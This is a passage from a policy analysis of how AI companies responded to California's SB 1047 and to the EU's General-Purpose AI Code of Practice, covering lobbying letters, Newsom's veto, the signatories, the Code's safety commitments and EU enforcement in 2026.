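| Publish protocols instead of filing them with the state | Partly | Companies publish a redacted copy and also send it to the attorney general |
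| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No | Contractors remain covered |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly | The $10 million minimum applies, together with a compute threshold |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Partly | The remedies no longer mention deletion, or secure storage |
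| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No | 72 hours |

By this count, the legislature met four of Anthropic's requests in full and five in part, and refused six. The count understates Anthropic's success, because the partial concessions included the two changes it cared about most. The bill's audit requirements became stricter after June. The June version required an auditor's certificate from 2028, while the final version required yearly audits from 2026, although the state would no longer accredit the auditors.

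Several of Anthropic's requests would have reduced its own costs or risks, which fits the weakening version of the capture account. For example, it asked for the removal of the uniform-pricing rule, which would have limited how it sold access to Claude, arguing that the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes. Anthropic also openly asked for narrower whistleblower protection. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about whistleblowers in their own long letters, according to The Markup.

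Other requests are hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic wanted the law to burden its smaller rivals. It asked that the agency be able to raise the threshold, which could have exempted more companies, and that the rule on fine-tuning apply only to "larger, better resourced companies". Anthropic already met the duty it most wanted to keep, which was to publish a safety framework.

### Anthropic's August letter

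On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) now judged the bill "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed.

Amodei saw three main benefits in the bill. Developers would have to adopt safety protocols and be truthful about them, whereas some had adopted none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public. Companies would have a reason to make their protocols effective, because a court would consider the protocols' quality after a disaster. The prospect of liability would also push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, not only in making models more capable. He thought "companies like ours" could manage the burden and wrote that the bill largely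 exempted smaller ones.

Amodei's remaining worries were mostly about how officials would use their powers. The Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for the auditors who would assess whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and this might bring back the prescriptive standards that Anthropic had opposed in July. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before any harm occurred. The customer checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower rules also remained. Amodei expected these burdens to be manageable if the state used good judgment.

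He also addressed two issues that came up again in later disputes. He thought transparency alone would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be better placed to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected serious potential for misuse within perhaps one to three years.

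The August letter is better evidence of Anthropic's attitude than the July one. In July, Anthropic had promised support only if the legislature made every change, and made no commitment if it made only some. The six refusals gave Anthropic a reason to oppose the bill or say nothing, but it judged the bill favorably even though it still contained audits, court orders and a reporting deadline the company disliked. Amodei assessed the bill's pros and cons but never wrote that Anthropic supported it and never asked Newsom to sign it, so Newsom could veto it without rejecting an outright request from the company.

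### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day and copied Newsom. In the letter, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but opposed the bill (OpenAI, 2024). It gave four reasons: national security is a federal matter, a patchwork of state laws would harm innovation, companies might leave California, and federal efforts were already under way. Wiener replied within hours in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Senator Scott Wiener's office, 2024).

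Kwon argued that the national security risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were best left to federal agencies, which had the expertise and could deal with the international consequences. He said that states competing with those agencies for scarce specialists would weaken both. Wiener replied that testing models for catastrophic capabilities could only strengthen national security, and cited endorsements from a retired Air Force lieutenant general, Jack Shanahan, and a former assistant secretary of defense, Andrew Weber.

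Kwon was right that most of the expertise was in the federal government. A state attorney general's office has little experience of judging whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. But that was not a reason for a state to do nothing, and the bill left considerable room for federal authority. Developers had to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. The bill's safety requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and no part of the law applied where federal law preempted it. The concern about scarce specialists was also weaker once the Frontier Model Division had been removed from the bill. The bill kept a nine-member board, with one seat for a weapons expert and one for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, though auditors and state lawyers would also have needed some specialist help.

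OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state laws would harm innovation, and wanted one set of federal policies. It compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which it described as primarily regulated by the federal government. The comparison is weaker for the internet, since California had passed its own data privacy law in 2018. Wiener said that under OpenAI's reasoning the state would never have passed that law, and Californians would have had no protection for their data while Congress failed to act.

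The prediction of a patchwork of state laws has held up fairly well. SB 1047 would have been the first law of its kind in the country. Two years later, California, New York and Illinois each had a frontier safety law, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. But the New York and Illinois laws drew on California's SB 53, so companies did not face three unrelated sets of rules. The predicted harm to innovation is harder to find. By September 2026, the lawmakers behind the three laws were asking companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so this doesn't settle what effect SB 1047 would have had.

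**Companies may leave California.** Kwon quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. Wiener called this a tired argument and said the industry had been wrong when it made the same argument about California's privacy law. He added that companies couldn't avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to any company doing business in California.

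His second point was open to dispute, because the bill defined a developer by the training it had carried out and did not mention business in California. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had raised this gap in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, arguing that state law normally stops at the state's borders, so a developer could escape the bill by moving away. If a court had agreed with the firm, relocation would have been a real option. Otherwise, a company could have avoided the law only by giving up Californian customers. The firm noted that Apple and Meta had both recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. OpenAI did not say in its letter that it would leave or withhold a model.

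**Federal efforts already exist.** OpenAI cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments leading companies had made to the White House, and several international declarations. It also named three bills in Congress it supported. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law, the CREATE AI Act would have widened access to computing power and data for research, and the NSF AI Education Act would have funded training and education.

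As OpenAI described them, none of the three bills would have required developers to test their models or be able to shut them down, so they could not have replaced SB 1047 even if Congress had passed them all. Congress passed none of them before its term ended in January 2025. The executive order came closer because it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The AI Safety Institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The voluntary commitments were never enforceable.

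OpenAI could not have known who would win the 2024 election, but the Republican platform adopted in July, a month before OpenAI's letter, promised to repeal the order. The Markup reported that Wiener was already citing this promise as a reason for a state law. In 2025 California House Democrats objected to a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, partly because there was no "meaningful federal alternative". OpenAI had relied on opposition to SB 1047 from members of the same delegation the year before. Amodei had expressed doubts about Congress on the same day as OpenAI's letter, and his forecast proved more accurate than OpenAI's.

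Wiener's best-known response was that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", which is nearly true. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the Board of Frontier Models, but only to argue that such matters should be left to the federal government. He did not call any duty too costly, too vague or impossible to carry out. Wiener went too far in concluding that OpenAI accepted the core provisions as reasonable, because a company that thinks a state should not legislate on the subject at all has no need to criticize individual provisions.

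The omission still matters for judging OpenAI's motives. If its only objection was that a state would impose the duties, it could have asked Congress to adopt them. It asked for "a clear set of AI policies" and named no duty for federal law to impose on frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both had published safety frameworks, so the bill's central requirement was close to what each company already did. How closely the bill matched their existing practice therefore cannot explain why they disagreed.

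### Google, Meta and open weights

Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Meta raised more specific objections in a five-page letter that its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the letter as the first time Meta had publicly opposed AI regulation at the state level.

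One of Sherman's two main complaints was that the bill required companies to meet standards that did not exist, since there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests it called for. Anthropic made a similar point in July but concluded that companies should write their own tests and answer for the results. Sherman's other complaint was that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be held responsible for everything other people did with them.

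Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing. The amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable a model on someone else's computer. A developer would still have had to take reasonable care over altered copies and address in its protocol the possibility that someone would remove the safeguards. A closed developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but Meta would have had to judge the risk of misuse once, before release.

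Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all depend on open development, shared Meta's concern. In August they told Wiener that they supported responsible AI but that the bill needed considerable improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. Their agreement doesn't prove Meta right, but it shows that an organization could hold this view without owning a frontier model.

SB 1047 would have had little immediate effect on Meta. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that even Meta's largest Llama model fell below the compute threshold. Meta's objection concerned its future models. At the industry's growth rate at the time, about 4.1-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Andreessen Horowitz, a successor would have crossed the threshold in roughly eight months.

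Supporters of open models also warned about China. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in The Markup that foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Chinese open-weight models later took the lead even though the bill failed.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the smaller companies

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, many of them startups, and argued on their behalf. More than 130 startup founders signed a separate letter from Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups. Wiener replied to both that the bill's $100 million minimum excluded startups.

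The firm replied that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the minimum applied to the computing power for a single model, and a company can raise that sum without spending it all on one training run. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the June version of the bill already limited the definition of a developer to those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing power.

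The firm's criticisms of the text's defects were better founded, and the final bill corrected several of them. In early August the bill still required a company officer to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, which the firm thought would lead lawyers to list every imaginable danger. The bill's definition of a shutdown covered models outside the developer's control, and nothing protected confidential material in audit reports from public records requests. The final version dropped the perjury penalty, limited the shutdown duty and exempted protocols and audit reports from disclosure. The firm saw progress but remained unsatisfied, as did some members of Congress. In a letter of 19 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still found substantial problems with its basic design.

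Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill could hurt startups even if it exempted them. Startups build on open models because they are cheap, and if the bill discouraged Meta from releasing one, they would have to do without it. The strength of this argument depends on how a company like Meta would have responded to a duty of reasonable care, and nobody had evidence of that in 2024.

The firm's broader objection was a version of the argument that regulation creates barriers to entry. It wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" and startups do not, so certification costs would handicap small companies and open-source projects to the benefit of big technology companies. But the companies it expected to benefit mostly opposed the bill, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and trade associations that represent large technology companies. Anthropic was the only large developer to say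 anything favorable about the bill before the last week of August.

### Musk's support

On 26 August, Musk wrote on X that California "should probably pass" the bill, though he called it "a tough call" that would upset some people. Fortune (2024) reported that he cited the risk to the public and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years.

*Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) noted that xAI would have been subject to the bill despite Musk's pledge to leave California. xAI had not yet published a safety framework, so the law would have required more new work from it than from OpenAI or Anthropic. Musk's support is therefore hard to explain as a wish to write existing practice into law.

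Musk's stated reason for supporting the bill fits his long record of warnings about AI. He was also linked to the bill's sponsors through Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser and executive director of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored the bill. He may also have wanted to constrain his rivals, since the bill would have bound OpenAI and Google as well, but nothing in his post suggests this.

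Musk also risked little in some ways by posting his support. He asked for no amendments and committed xAI to nothing, and the state Senate had already approved an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day by 29 to 9. However, Newsom had taken no public position, so the bill might still have failed.

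### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons.

He objected first to the use of cost and computing power to decide which models the law covered. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". Andreessen Horowitz had nearly the opposite complaint, fearing that the bill would reach too many companies. Compute thresholds do have the weakness he described, but it is an odd reason to reject any control over the largest models. The bill also directed the Government Operations Agency to update the compute threshold every year, although the $100 million minimum would still have excluded cheaper models.

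Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Andreessen Horowitz had similarly argued that regulation should start when a product reaches consumers, not while a company is developing it. But a model able to help with a biological weapon may be used almost entirely for harmless tasks. The bill's supporters wanted developers to test for that ability regardless of where customers used the model.

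His remaining reason was that the approach was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He wrote that rules had to keep pace with the technology and that federal and state agencies were still studying the risks.

Newsom sided with Wiener on OpenAI's leading premise, disagreeing with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed that safety protocols were necessary and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He did not mention open-weight models or repeat the claim that companies would leave, though he warned against curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The companies that opposed the bill got the veto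 they wanted, but Newsom's message does not show that their arguments led to it.

In his office's response to the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He complained that Newsom's office had not raised these points while the legislature could still change the text. He also said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that, on the day of the veto, Newsom announced he had enlisted outside experts to help the state develop safeguards. Wiener said he would work with them on a new bill in 2025.

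## The EU Code in July 2025: who signed, and why Meta and xAI held back

After Newsom's veto, the next rules the companies faced came from Europe. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and asked companies to sign before 1 August, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters, while xAI signed one and Meta signed none. OpenAI and Google had opposed SB 1047 but accepted the Code, which describes safety work in more detail than the bill did, while Meta opposed both the bill and the Code.

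### How the Code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act imposes the same duties on Meta and OpenAI. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules; give information to companies that build products on their models; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

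The Code describes one way to meet most of these obligations. Its transparency chapter covers documentation and information for other companies, its copyright chapter covers the copyright policy, and its safety and security chapter covers Article 55. No chapter covers the public summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* describes the separate form that the AI Office wrote for it. A company must therefore publish the summary whether or not it signs the Code.

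*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the Code as a help to companies while outside bodies develop technical standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite them to sign any updated version. Companies that signed in 2025 therefore did not agree in advance to later changes.

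The Commission checks whether signatories follow the Code instead of examining their compliance with the Act from scratch. It also promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. The Commission warned that such companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about their practices.

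The law firm William Fry concluded that the Code had become "something far closer to a baseline" than a voluntary framework. The firm's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned of a two-tier system in which signatories had a year's shelter and other companies had none. The shelter protected signatories less than it seems, because the Commission could not enforce these duties against anyone until 2 August 2026. The gap analysis matters more, because it compares even companies that reject the Code against it.

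### What signatories agree to do

Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form for each model. The form covers the model's license, design, intended uses, training method, data sources, and use of energy and computing power. The company keeps the form for ten years, shows it to the AI Office on request, and has 14 days to give other companies the parts they need. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

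The copyright chapter has five measures:

- The company writes a copyright policy and names the people responsible for it.
- When its software collects pages from the web, it takes only content it can lawfully reach. It does not get around paywalls, and it leaves out sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers.
- It obeys machine-readable refusals, such as a robots.txt file, in which a website tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone.
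- It adds safeguards that make the model less likely to reproduce protected works, and forbids infringing uses in its terms or documentation.
- It gives rights holders a contact point and deals with their complaints.

A company that does all this may still lose a copyright case, because the courts decide what copyright law requires.

The safety and security chapter is much longer. Its text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments, which together set out the following process:

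1. **Framework.** The company writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, the precautions for each level, and the points during development at which it will run extra tests. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days, and the company reassesses the framework at least once a year.
2. **Identification.** The company looks for systemic risks and describes how each could lead to harm. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
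3. **Analysis.** It tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. After release it keeps watching for problems. It also gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.
4. **Decision.** It compares the results with its risk levels, allowing a margin for error, and continues only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add precautions and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.
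5. **Protection.** It chooses safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack, such as filtering the training data or releasing the model in stages. It also protects the weights from outsiders and from its own staff.
6. **Report.** By the time of release it sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and includes the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. It updates the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.
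7. **Responsibility.** A board committee or independent body oversees the work. One executive manages the risks, and another, who does not run research or products, monitors how well that is done.
8. **Incidents.** It reports a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen.

The company also keeps records of this work, and publishes summaries of its framework and reports where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

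Much of this resembles what SB 1047 would have required. The Code has no equivalent of the bill's yearly independent audit or its provision for a state lawsuit over damages. But signatories commit to continuous work over the life of a model, and they show the regulator their reasoning each time they release one. OpenAI's 2024 letter implied that it objected more to a state making such rules than to the rules themselves, and its decision to sign the Code supports that reading.

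### Lobbying and the drafts

Drafting of the code began in July 2024. The European Commission says the process involved more than 1,400 participants, three rounds of consultation, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. She meant this as a reason to sign, but two campaign groups complained that the process had given large technology companies privileged access.

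The largest companies made some of their objections in public. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in Brussels that the draft's requirements were unworkable and technically infeasible, and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. That month Kent Walker, who holds a similar post at Google, called the draft a step in the wrong direction. Google particularly disliked its terms on copyright and outside testing. The Trump administration also pressed the Commission that spring to drop the Code.

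The text changed considerably between drafts. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks that every company would have to examine. The final version lists the four named above and leaves out large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. A company must still consider risks to fundamental rights, but it has more freedom to conclude that its model poses none. The third draft, from March 2025, had sixteen safety commitments, and the final version has ten, partly because the experts merged some. The third draft would also have made companies that obtained datasets from others try to find out whether the makers had respected websites' refusals, but the final copyright chapter drops this measure.

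These changes moved in the direction the companies wanted, as the weakening version of the capture account predicts, but that does not prove that lobbying caused them. The experts who wrote the safety chapter described "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and a code that exceeded the Act could have been challenged even without lobbying. The companies also did not get everything they wanted, since the code kept outside testing. According to Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), the tweaks to the copyright terms would keep AI growing for now but create new difficulties.

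Companies also asked for more time. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 but came ten weeks late, leaving companies about three weeks to study it before the duties applied. On 3 July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused the next day, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

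### Why the others signed

On the day the Commission published the Code, Mistral said it would sign. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined the call for a pause a week earlier, so the company's signature is weak evidence that it liked the rules.

OpenAI announced on 11 July that it intended to sign the Code if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the text. It presented signing as part of a commitment to give Europeans capable and secure models, and said the Code was compatible with its existing safety work. But it also complained that Europe had concentrated too much on regulation. It announced plans to expand there, so it had commercial as well as legal reasons to stay on good terms with European governments.

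Anthropic gave the warmest response, in an announcement on 21 July. It said that the Code advanced principles it had long supported (transparency, safety and accountability) and that the required frameworks built on practices like its own. It asked for the standards to remain flexible as the technology changed. As with SB 1047, Anthropic approved of a duty close to what it already did, but it accepted more detailed requirements in the Code than it had wanted in California.

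Google signed with reservations. Walker wrote on 30 July that the final text was better than the early drafts and that he hoped it would help Europeans get good AI tools quickly. He still worried that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe by departing from EU copyright law, delaying approvals, and imposing requirements that could expose trade secrets.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in mid-July that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. He welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with the industry. Microsoft has since signed the full code.

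Google made a complaint about copyright similar to xAI's and one about the burden on innovation similar to Meta's, but it signed the whole Code. xAI signed only one chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

### Meta's refusal

Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a statement quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that Meta, like the European companies that had asked for a delay, feared such overreach would hold back frontier models in Europe and the businesses built on them.

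Kaplan's statement, like OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, did not identify a single provision. His two grounds can still be checked against the text.

The Code contains a great deal of uncertain language. A signatory must adopt "appropriate" safeguards, give access to "an adequate number" of evaluators and keep its framework "state-of-the-art", and nobody can know in advance exactly what the AI Office will accept. The experts who wrote the safety chapter also asked the Commission to clarify which providers its duties covered. Fifteen months later, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still interpreting one of the ten safety commitments, the one on who in a company is responsible for risk. It focused on the measure that divides this responsibility into four roles, which it found most in need of clarification.

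But a company that refuses to sign still faces this uncertainty. It must comply with Article 55, which is shorter and vaguer than the Code, and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. The Commission also published guidelines on the day Kaplan made his statement, explaining when a model counts as general-purpose, when it poses systemic risk, and who counts as its provider. Signing could add a different legal risk, because a regulator or an opponent in court could use a broken commitment against the company. Kaplan did not make this argument, and a signatory could limit the risk by withdrawing.

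His other reason has more support in the text. The table compares five of the Code's measures with the Act's articles. It also mentions the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties.

| The Code | The Act's articles | Does the Code go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the AI Office a full risk report by the time of release | Keep documentation and provide it on request | Yes |
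| Give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with few safeguards | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Yes, though a recital mentions outside testing as an option |
| Divide responsibility for risk among the board and executives | Assess and reduce systemic risks | It adds detail; a recital gives governance processes as an example |
| Report incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report serious incidents without undue delay | It adds deadlines |
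| Reduce infringing outputs and handle complaints | Adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Arguably; the article mentions neither |

The Code's duties may also begin earlier than the Act's. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang Ying's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that this leaves a gap for models a company is still testing internally. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter, however, agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Code relies on a recital that mentions a model's whole life, but Meta could reasonably say that the binding text is narrower.

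The Commission's answer is that the Code "does not impose obligations". This is legally correct, since the Code is guidance and a company that thinks a measure exceeds the Act can comply in another way. But the answer is incomplete, because the Commission also expects companies outside the Code to compare their measures with it. The Code would in effect extend the Act if the AI Office treated every gap as a failure to comply, but not if it accepted different methods that achieved the same safety. Kaplan was right that the Code asks for things the Act's articles do not name, but "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, because most of these measures are ways of carrying out duties the Act imposes.

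### Open weights and copyright as possible reasons

Kaplan didn't mention open weights or copyright, so it is an inference that either motivated Meta. Open weights are the more obvious explanation, because Meta had made them central to its case against SB 1047 a year earlier.

Parts of the safety chapter fit open-weight models badly. A company that finds a risk unacceptable may have to recall the model, which an open-weight developer cannot do. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by further training, which anyone with the weights can try. The chapter's examples of good practice include withholding the weights at first. A company can study how customers use a model it hosts, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy.

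Other parts of the chapter make allowances for open release, and some favor it. The chapter calls for safeguards that take the release strategy into account, and lists ways to monitor a model after it has been downloaded, such as following public forums, software repositories and known malware. A company can give independent evaluators access by publishing the weights. The duty to protect a model from theft ends when the company publishes its weights, and does not apply to a model less capable than one that is already open. Open developers therefore avoid some of the most expensive security work.

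Mistral, which has released many open-weight models, signed the Code. OpenAI released its own open-weight family within weeks of saying it would sign. Their decisions show that a company can sign the Code and release open-weight models, but the burden is lighter for models too small to count as systemic risks.

Later events also suggest that open weights do not fully explain why Meta did not sign. For four months after Meta introduced its Muse models in April 2026, it released none of their weights, so the open-weight difficulties did not apply to its leading model and it could have signed the Code. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission still did not list Meta as a signatory. This evidence is suggestive at best, because by then Meta had returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer and may have been planning to do so all along. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which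 all release open weights, were not on the list either.

Copyright is a weaker explanation. Authors had sued Meta in California for training its Llama models on pirated books, and the Code asks signatories not to crawl websites that persistently infringe copyright. Meta won a ruling in that case in June 2025, but the judge said other authors might succeed with better evidence. Anthropic lost part of a similar lawsuit over pirated books the same week and signed the copyright chapter a month later. Meta could also have left that chapter out, as xAI did. *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had confirmed on 17 July, the day before Kaplan's statement, that companies could choose among the chapters. Meta rejected all three, so its refusal does not show which one it disliked most.

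### xAI's partial signature

xAI used this freedom to choose. It announced on 31 July that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright terms were clearly an overreach, according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It did not explain what was wrong with the transparency chapter, which it also left unsigned.

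Of the Code's three chapters, xAI signed only the one on safety, which demands by far the most work in testing, staff and reports to the regulator. This suggests that it objected less to the work of compliance than to disclosing and limiting its use of data. Its choice is also consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047, which contained safety duties and nothing about copyright.

A less flattering interpretation is that xAI signed the safety chapter because the Act's safety duties would bind it anyway, and signing made compliance simpler and let it claim to support safety with little extra effort. But the Act also imposes duties on transparency and copyright, and signing those chapters would have simplified compliance too. xAI must have thought that they would be a greater burden than proving compliance on its own.

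xAI has fought a similar rule in California. A state law in force since 1 January 2026 requires companies that make generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used for training. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) recounts. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He wrote that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

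By May the company had appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief in the appeal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs more information about these systems and that large companies control access to it. The lawsuit makes it more likely that xAI's objection to the European terms was sincere, since the company has spent money and risked a public defeat on much the same point. It does not show whether xAI wants to protect real trade secrets or to avoid giving evidence to rights holders who might sue.

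Because xAI rejected two of the Code's chapters, it must show the AI Office by other means that its technical documentation is complete, that companies building on Grok receive the information they need, and that its policy respects EU copyright law, including websites' opt-outs. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which would compare xAI's measures with those two chapters.

It must also publish a summary of its training content, like every other provider. The signatories were slow to publish theirs. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found at one point that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The blogger Maynard, who collects summaries made on the Commission's form, later counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers. His collection included one for Muse Spark from Meta, which had refused to sign the Code,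 but none from xAI or from Anthropic and Mistral, which had both signed it.

Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had all published summaries of their training data by August 2026, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by AIAL, a research group in Ireland. AIAL assessed 38 summaries and gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it collected data from, although the form calls for them. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. AIAL also criticized OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, which all signed the full Code, for vague or incomplete entries.

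### Enforcement from August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Meta's Llama 3.1 and other older models, but not its newer Muse family.

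Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The experts behind the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. An office this small has a strong reason to rely on the Code, because checking many companies against one set of commitments is easier than judging each company's own system of compliance.

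Sources disagree on when the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. The best evidence points to 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models. That date fits an interview Virkkunen gave to Euractiv, a news outlet that covers the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reported that the Commission had sent the requests that week. Huxiu's summary gives 29 August, but the requests cannot have gone out that late, and the article itself gives 29 August as the day Virkkunen confirmed them.

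The Commission questioned some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security: how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these companies had either not published the training summary or not answered informal questions about copyright.

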